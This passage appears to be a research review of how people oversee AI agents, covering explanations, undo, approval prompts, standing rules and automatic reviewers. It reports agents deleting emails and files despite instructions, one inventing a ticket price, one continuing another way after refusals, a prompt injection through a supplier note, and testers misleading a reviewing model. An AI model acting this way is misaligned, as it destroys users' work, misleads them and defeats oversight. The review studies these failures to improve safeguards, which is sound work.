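People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this, because "find the aquarium's prices, multiply by four, compare with the annual pass" is a good plan. The mistake was a price the agent invented while carrying it out. The specification drew people's attention to the details instead, and several praised it for showing what the agent had assumed or failed to find. But some felt lost without the order of events, and they turned to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

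Each summary came with different tasks, which seriously weakens the comparison because the specification may have had the easier errors. People also spent about a third longer on the specification, which may partly explain why they caught more. The difference between the best and worst summaries was six judgements.

The third study was better controlled. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which tasks were paired with which design, and asked people to spend about five minutes on each task.

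| | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The percentages correspond to an improvement of only two judgements, from 35 to 37 correct out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new design helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner but did not help them find more, and they were more confident about the 11 they missed.

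The ticks may have caused that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss the error elsewhere. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements but would still be glad to have them all.

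The study had too few participants to settle much. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline. The interval for speed includes zero, so the gain may be due to chance, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the designs. The participants were also technology workers who knew they were there to look for errors. Ordinary users might do better or worse, though there is little reason to expect them to be more careful.

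Even so, the increase in confidence fits what larger experiments have found. The explanations tested by Bansal, Wu and colleagues and those in the job application study also made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. The evidence of failures in the first study does not depend on a statistical comparison, because the researchers could see what people had overlooked.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

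Some explanations do reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, since people could solve it about as quickly as they could check the answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn more from being right.

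A route drawn on a maze is an ideal explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. A job applicant's score can't be checked this way. To find out whether it is right, users have to assess the applicant themselves, which is the task they wanted help with.

A simple calculation shows how cheap the check has to be. Let *d* be the time the user would need to do the task herself, *v* the time to check the system's result, and *p* the chance that the result is right. If her check catches every error, and she then does the task herself, the system saves her time on average only if

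*v* < *p* × *d*

With a ten-minute task and a system that is right 80% of the time, she has to finish checking within eight minutes. But she could also skip the check and accept the result. Let *h* be the time an unnoticed error would eventually cost her, and *q* the share of errors that her check catches. Checking is then better than accepting blindly only if

*v* < *q* × (1 − *p*) × (*h* − *d*)

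In the third Magentic-UI study, people using the new design spent an average of 221 seconds per answer and caught 13 of 24 errors. If the agent were right 80% of the time, checking this way would be worthwhile only if an unnoticed error would lose the user at least 34 minutes more than redoing the task. If it were right 98% of the time, the difference would have to be nearly six hours. An explanation that takes minutes to check is therefore of little use for everyday tasks done by a reliable agent.

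Designers can make checking easier by showing the result instead of the reasoning behind it. The developer who lost 48,000 files would have had to read the agent's script closely, and know how Windows links work, to see that it would delete his working files. A list of the files the script was about to delete, grouped by where they really were, would have let him see in seconds that most of them were in his own folders, even without knowing the cause.

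## Do settings, corrections and undo give people control?

A user who sees from such a list that a script is about to delete her own files still needs a way to stop it. If she sees the list a minute too late, she needs a way to get the files back. Interfaces offer different controls at different points in a task. For an agent that tidies an inbox, they might look like this:

| When | Control | Example |
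|---|---|---|
| Before | Settings | She excludes her lawyer's mail on the settings page. |
| Before | Editing the plan | The agent proposes to archive newsletters and delete old receipts, and she crosses out the receipts. |
| During | Pausing or stopping | She sees the wrong messages disappearing and presses Stop. |
| During | Taking over | She sorts the difficult messages herself, then lets the agent continue. |
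| After | Correcting | She moves a misfiled message, and the agent files similar ones differently from then on. |
| After | Undoing | She restores the deleted messages. |

A user has to foresee a problem to choose a good setting for it. She has to be watching at the right moment to stop the agent, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. She can correct or undo a mistake she didn't foresee or see happen, but only if she notices it later and can still repair it.

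*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identified six recurring designs in 22 publicly available agent systems. Agents show their plans and actions as they work, and users can interrupt them or take over. Users can also set their own rules, including when the agent must ask for approval, and can edit what it remembers about them. Some agents have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise while the agent is on a banking or email site. Agents that can run commands on a computer often do so in a sandbox, and the interface shows this.

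These designs have gaps. Feng and colleagues point out that a user in watch mode may not be paying attention, and that few developers tell users whether the sandbox is still intact. Undo is not among the six designs, and they mention safe rollback only as a problem that designers of interruption and takeover controls have to solve. Stopping an agent can also cause problems. If it is halfway through moving 300 photographs, an immediate stop may leave them split between two folders, but letting it finish may make the mistake worse.

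### Feeling in control

Whether a user feels in control is a separate question from whether she can make the system do what she wants.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. Most had to choose between their own judgement and a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions as much as they liked.

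In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

It makes sense to prefer a model that one can adjust, since nobody has to adjust it. But people who wanted to correct the model's errors should have cared how far they could move its predictions. With a limit of 2 percentiles, they could have reduced an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best.

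People who could adjust the model slightly made more accurate predictions, because more of them used it and it predicted better than they did. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, thought better of it and were more willing to use an algorithm again. A company might offer the same small adjustments to win acceptance for a system that is worse than its users' own judgement, although Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this.

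Some controls don't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider for the popularity of posts, and the broken version just shuffled the posts. When the feed did not match people's expectations, they often blamed themselves.

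The broken slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but a larger study found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a broken slider, a trivial button or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points, also on a seven-point scale. Follow-up tests with 123 regular Twitter users also found a small effect.

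One reason is that only 28% of the people with the broken slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The rise was similarly small among people who used the working slider, so feeling in control did not indicate whether the slider worked. The 2018 result therefore no longer supports a general claim that fake controls please people, but a user's sense of control is still a poor test of whether a setting works.

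People who trust a setting that does not do what it seems to do may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a Facebook setting that offered to share a user's data with "Friends Only". Facebook still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used, and users could not have discovered this by checking the setting. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle a case over it.

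People's preferences are also an unreliable guide. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested redesigned TikTok feeds meant to strengthen people's sense of agency, the feeling of directing their own actions. Participants liked a feed divided into pages best, but its measured effects were subtler than those of a less popular design.

### Buttons that change little

Dragging an email into a folder moves it there, but pressing "Not interested" under a YouTube video only gives the recommender some evidence about the user's taste, which it may weight lightly.

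In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation ran a randomised experiment to test how well such buttons work, with 22,722 volunteers who used its tool for studying YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
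| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A user who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted videos would still have seen about 89 after pressing "Not interested". One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who fell ill from eating cookie dough. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending similar stories, including one about a man who microdosed dark web mushrooms.

In Mozilla's survey of 2,758 people, many said YouTube's feedback buttons changed nothing. The buttons had only a small effect, which is easy to miss because users can't see what YouTube would have recommended otherwise. These people had used YouTube for far longer than the minute that Hsu and colleagues gave their participants. Over time, people can apparently learn that a control is weak if what they rejected keeps coming back.

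Mozilla campaigns for stronger controls, and its measure may count as failures some recommendations that users did not mean to block. Someone who rejects the cookie dough video may dislike medical stories, dislike that channel, or have already seen the video, and the recommender has to infer which. The audit is also four years old, and YouTube may have since changed its recommender. Still, the volunteers had no button that reliably removed a kind of video they did not want.

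Designers can give users firmer control by offering settings that the system can apply without guessing what the user means. After a recommender produces its list, a simple filter can remove every video from a named channel, whereas a request for "fewer videos like this" requires the system to infer which videos count as similar.

Some people want this kind of control even when a chatbot infers their requirements from conversation. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people choose laptops with such a chatbot. One participant asked for simple filters like those on Amazon, and another wanted to sort the laptops by price. A third participant was confused because the chatbot had ranked a laptop lower over a storage requirement they had never stated. A visible storage filter would have exposed the wrong inference and let the participant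 remove it with a click. Most of the seven were still willing to use such a chatbot, mainly because it saved them effort.

### Correcting an agent step by step

An agent makes many decisions between the request and the result, so users may want to correct one of them without starting again. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before and during the work. But even with a good plan, its agent made up a ticket price for an aquarium.

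*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or has made a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees what the agent did and why. If one formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows the formula and the cells it draws on, so the user does not have to inspect all 500. The user can then ask a question, correct that step in their own words or let the agent continue.

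An earlier version of PISTA showed that people need more than the ability to edit an agent's steps. Five of the eight people who tried it hesitated to change a step because they could not tell how this would affect later ones, and the system also had no way to go back. In the newer version, if an edit affects later steps, the agent reworks them in a separate branch and keeps the original. Users can switch between the two versions and compare them. In the main study, 15 of the 16 participants used the branches, more than used any other feature whose use the researchers recorded.

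These 16 people, mostly graduate students, did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts, such as calculating prices from a second sheet or removing duplicates.

| | PISTA | Agent that only summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
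| Average length of a request | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

PISTA made corrections easier because people could name the one thing they wanted changed. With the other agent, they had to restate the task and worried that it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. They sent an average of 4.00 requests to the other agent and fewer to PISTA, although the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 2.19 and 3.18. Their explanations were also fuller with PISTA, which suggests that they understood the work better.

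The evidence that PISTA helped people find errors is much weaker. With it, they found about one extra problem in every three sessions, a difference that chance could easily produce with 16 people. The count also includes problems that the tool itself pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues did not plant a known set of errors, so the study does not show what share of errors people missed. Nearly half of the work remained undone or wrong with either agent.

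Participants nevertheless felt more in control with PISTA and trusted it more, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. One said that this trust made thorough checking feel less necessary, which could be a problem because the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, because reviewing the finished work is not enough. Their results support this for understanding and ease of correction, but not yet for accuracy.

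Several participants thought step-by-step control would matter more in tasks where errors are more likely and the steps depend more on one another. They may be right, because an early mistake in such a task can spoil more of the later work. But the study used only short tasks, which a financial expert judged people could finish within 15 minutes. In a longer task, users would have to sit through more pauses. In the preliminary study, people found that very small steps disrupted their work, while large ones were hard to check.

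### Why an instruction is not a limit

Summer Yue's agent, OpenClaw, deleted hundreds of her emails despite a clear instruction to wait for her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long session no longer fits, the agent replaces it with a summary, and according to Yue, the summary left out her instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of such agents, whose summaries can omit a clearly stated prohibition.

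Yue said that the weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. That success was poor evidence about the real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the step that failed. She was also unsure whether she had found the whole cause. She had earlier deleted the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

When she saw the messages disappearing, she ordered the agent to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that she tried twice, in different words, before ending the agent's processes by hand. The agent has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other text, but when a user ends a process, the operating system closes the program regardless of how the agent interpreted the message.

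| Control | What carries it out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "don't delete anything" | The agent's model | The agent loses the instruction or misinterprets it. |
| Giving the agent access that does not allow deletion | The mail server | The agent cannot make deletions that the user wants. |
| Typing "stop" | The agent's model | The agent reads the message too late or carries on regardless. |
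| Ending the program | The operating system | The user has to reach the computer, and the deleted mail is still gone. |

Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a firm rule to its memory that it must get her approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a remark in a conversation, because the agent can read it again in each session. But the rule is still text that the model has to interpret, so saving it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

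Enforced limits, however, are blunt. A mail server can block every deletion, but it cannot block only the deletion of "anything I might need later", because someone or something has to judge what that includes. Users therefore still need instructions for finer distinctions, and can use enforced limits to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, a user could let an agent move messages to the bin but not empty it, so that she could recover any message it might misjudge.

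### What undo requires

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of his constitutional law notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). It then said it had deleted them through "my own carelessness". Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, the file storage service.

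*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files and that Claude could not reach them. Baude needed those versions because a service that mirrors a folder also mirrors its deletions.

To undo an agent's work, a user first needs a record of what it changed. A professor may not notice that one paragraph is missing from one of 400 files, though he would soon notice a missing syllabus. But a record is of little use without the old contents, as the developer who lost 48,000 files found with Git.

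The copy also has to be somewhere the agent cannot damage it. The agent that deleted lifeof_jer's database removed the backups with the same command. A Mac normally keeps deleted files in the Trash, but Claude Cowork deleted more than 15,000 of Nick Davidov's family photographs with typed commands, which bypass it. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that standard recovery tools failed, and that Apple's support staff helped restore the photographs through an iCloud feature. Designers built the Trash for people who delete files by hand, so it offers little protection from an agent that uses typed commands.

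Even a complete copy may be awkward to use if the user has done more work since the mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites 200 photo captions, and its user then adds 30 new ones by hand. If she restores a copy made before the agent's changes, she loses her own captions too. She needs a way to reverse only the agent's changes, which is harder if she or the agent has since built on them. PISTA's branches handle this by redoing the later steps, but they cover only what happens inside the spreadsheet.

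Undo also depends on noticing the mistake in time, since many services delete old versions after a while. Let *e* be the chance that an action goes wrong and *n* the chance that the user notices while she can still undo it. If restoring the file takes time *r*, and losing it for good costs her time *h*, the average loss per action is

*e* × [*n* × *r* + (1 − *n*) × *h*]

Suppose one in 100 of an agent's actions destroys a file that would take the user 40 hours to recreate. Without undo, the average loss is 24 minutes per action. If the user can restore a file in five minutes and notices 90% of the losses in time, the average falls to about 2.4 minutes. Cutting the restoring time to one minute would barely change that, but noticing 99% of the losses would reduce it to about 0.3 minutes. A designer who already offers undo can therefore often help more by listing what the agent deleted, or by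 keeping old versions for longer, than by making undo faster.

Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can delete its own copy of an email it has sent, but it cannot make the recipient forget the contents. It can ask for a payment back, but the refund depends on somebody else. Some email programs offer to "undo" sending by holding each message for a few seconds before it leaves, and an agent could hold its messages for an hour. The user could then change her mind, but only if she looks at the message within that hour. Stopping the agent or repairing its work cannot bring back a message that has already gone, which is why many agents ask for approval before they send anything.

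## Does asking for approval before each action protect people?

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a single action. The program that runs the agent holds the action back until she answers, so the prompt can stop a deletion even if the model no longer has her instruction not to delete anything, but only if she refuses the deletion.

Prompts are one of three designs in use. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old timesheet that its user never mentioned:

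| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user sees a prompt and clicks "Allow" or "Deny". |
| Model review | A second model compares the deletion with her request, then lets it run, blocks it or asks her. |
| Standing rules | The system looks up the rule she set in advance for all deletions: allow, ask or never. |

Products often mix these designs. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user of its programming agent can approve a single action or, with one click, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer review by a model as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users cannot always control this review.

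### Setting rules in advance

Standing rules seem appealing because users can decide once, before the work starts, in terms they understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 US residents who did not work in software.

Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly about the trip and read private messages.

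One group answered a prompt for every action. A second group answered prompts for ten actions, because a model had reviewed the actions beforehand and let the other eight through. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, were in none of these categories and ran automatically.

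| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was small enough to be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once.

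The rules protected people so little because most of them still left the decision to the user. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which brought up a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with standing rules also approved prompts more readily than the other groups, and did so for all seven overreach actions. For instance, 74% of those asked let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% of those asked to approve each action. Part of this gap arose because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and were not asked. But that cannot explain why more overreach actions ran overall. If people with rules had approved their prompts at the first group's rate of 40%, about 39% of all the overreach actions would have run, much the same as without rules, but 60% did.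 Yan did not collect people's reasons, but they may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, or assumed that any action they were asked about must fit those rules.

People had reason to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and people's "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. Private information was the exception, because both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing necessary. Even there, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", but they could not have known what the assistant would try.

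Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance that she had not requested. Approvals that contradicted people's own earlier answers are harder to excuse in this way. Yan had asked people about similar actions before the simulation, and they later approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned something they had said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details or stopped applying their own standard.

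The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. It compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so it cannot show which difference mattered. Yan also recruited some people for the rules group alone after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger among people who joined earlier. The experiment was a weak test of model review because the model passed all seven overreach actions to the user and blocked nothing itself. That group's result therefore also reflects people's decisions.

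Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although standing rules let through about 50% more overreach than approval of each action.

A working product would also have to recognise which rule covers an action. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The experiment avoided this problem by setting the categories by hand, so rules in a real product might protect people even less.

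### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, but programmers who work with agents can face hundreds. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

These percentages do not show that people are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97. A better test is to plant dangerous commands and count the refusals.

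Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer alone.

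Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning, which could explain some of the drop.

Anthropic published these figures to defend a new default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans would start in auto mode instead of asking about each action. The test also gave people little reason to be careful, because the projects were not theirs and they would not have had to deal with a destroyed test environment. A programmer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own work. For these reasons, the true gap could be smaller than 75 percentage points, but it is unlikely to disappear.

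Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because they are working on live databases, where any mistake is more serious.

Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the automatic reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

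### What the second model misses

Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway it. A fast first check flags suspicious commands, and a slower check then reasons about them. Together, the two checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

In March, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Usually it had correctly flagged the command as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks each action carefully, and in August it still advised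 people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

OpenAI uses a similar design. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent took 9,280 of these within its sandbox, where it needed no permission. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but a second model reviewed them instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

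The second model also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating it as a security guarantee, because testers misled it into approving commands.

### How people avoid prompts

Without review by a model, commands would often run with no review at all. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some 43% had a rule that covered a whole programming language, such as Python. This is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete a folder as easily as any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules for Python among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff.

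Standing rules can therefore fail in opposite ways. The rules Yan's participants wrote before seeing any prompts left nearly every decision open. Many programmers, after seeing a great many prompts, write rules that let the system make nearly every decision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a system should not treat repeated approval as proof that the user wants a permanent rule.

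People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching works when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it would not have protected the developer whose agent deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds.

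### What a prompt needs to show

A prompt may not give even an attentive user the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do. Because every report involves damage, the reports cannot show how often prompts prevented it.

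Sometimes an action is harmful only because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

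Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
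| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last design showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The design did not label this a violation, so she still had to compare the action with her restriction.

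Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to add an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more harmless requests.

These volunteers probably caught more unsafe requests than they would have in daily use, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe and they had reason to expect trouble. With the ordinary short prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, whereas Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, refused 13.6%. The tasks and people also differed, but the gap would fit with people checking less carefully for something they seldom find. A design that works in a short experiment may lose much of its advantage after a month of harmless prompts.

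People's reports of their own habits are more reassuring than what Anthropic observed. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 107 of them answered questions about prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were different people, but if most professionals paid special attention to dangerous commands, the testers would probably have caught more than one in seven.

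### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also show users a plan for the whole job before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests for a single permission. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A plan is plausibly easier for a user to check than a series of individual actions. She has only one plan to read, and she reads it before the work begins, so it doesn't interrupt anything. It is also in ordinary language, so she can compare it with what she wanted. Few people can do that with a long command in the middle of a job.

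But plans also give people more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather build the feature another way, whereas she has no opinion about most of the commands needed to build it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, note that some products let users attach comments or changes to a plan, so a rejection may be a step in improving it.

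Refusing a single command often leaves unclear whether the agent may pursue the same goal another way. One person told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. It was unclear whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. The user may have objected to the purpose, but the prompt let them refuse only one way of achieving it. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify which they are refusing, for instance by distinguishing "do not read my password file" from "do not do anything that needs my password".

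The 39% figure does not show that people would catch a dangerous plan, because nobody deliberately included one to test them. A plan also cannot show a mistake that the agent has yet to make. The developer who lost 48,000 files could reasonably have approved his agent's plan, since there would have been no reason for it to mention the links inside the old test copy.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

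One advantage prompts still have over an automatic reviewer is that they establish who is responsible for an action. Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue in his debate with Maes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes products from OpenAI and Amazon that pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the record shows who agreed to the payment.

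This is fair only if the person could have seen what was wrong. In the invoice example, the record would show that the user approved the transfer, although an ordinary prompt would not have shown the fact that made it forbidden. The company could then blame the user but would be no better protected. The same document reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of such prompts.

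Approval prompts can also teach people what an agent does. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners learn mainly from what they can observe. One practitioner found individual prompts easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once the prompts were off. A few days of prompts may be a useful introduction for a beginner, but they are a slow way to keep an experienced user informed. A lasting record of the agent's activity, which 58% of those surveyed wanted, can inform people without stopping the work.

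The case for approval prompts is strongest when they are rare and reserved for actions that nobody can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs that applies a simple version of this rule. By default, its agents ask before submitting every job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

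Asking for approval only before irreversible actions can save users a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and, as in Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of them are irreversible. If the user spends 33 seconds on each decision, the median time with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, checking all 1,000 would take more than nine hours. Checking only the eight irreversible ones would take less than five minutes.

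Making prompts rare is probably not enough. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Prompts therefore also have to state the consequence, such as "This will permanently delete 48,218 files outside the test copy". None of these experiments followed people who received only rare, informative prompts over several weeks, so the case for such prompts rests on combining results from different studies.

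Designers can reliably pick out the few actions that need approval when a particular button always submits a job or makes a payment. When an agent writes its own commands, designers need a classifier to decide which ones need approval, so making prompts rare makes safety depend less on the user's attention and more on the classifier's accuracy.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

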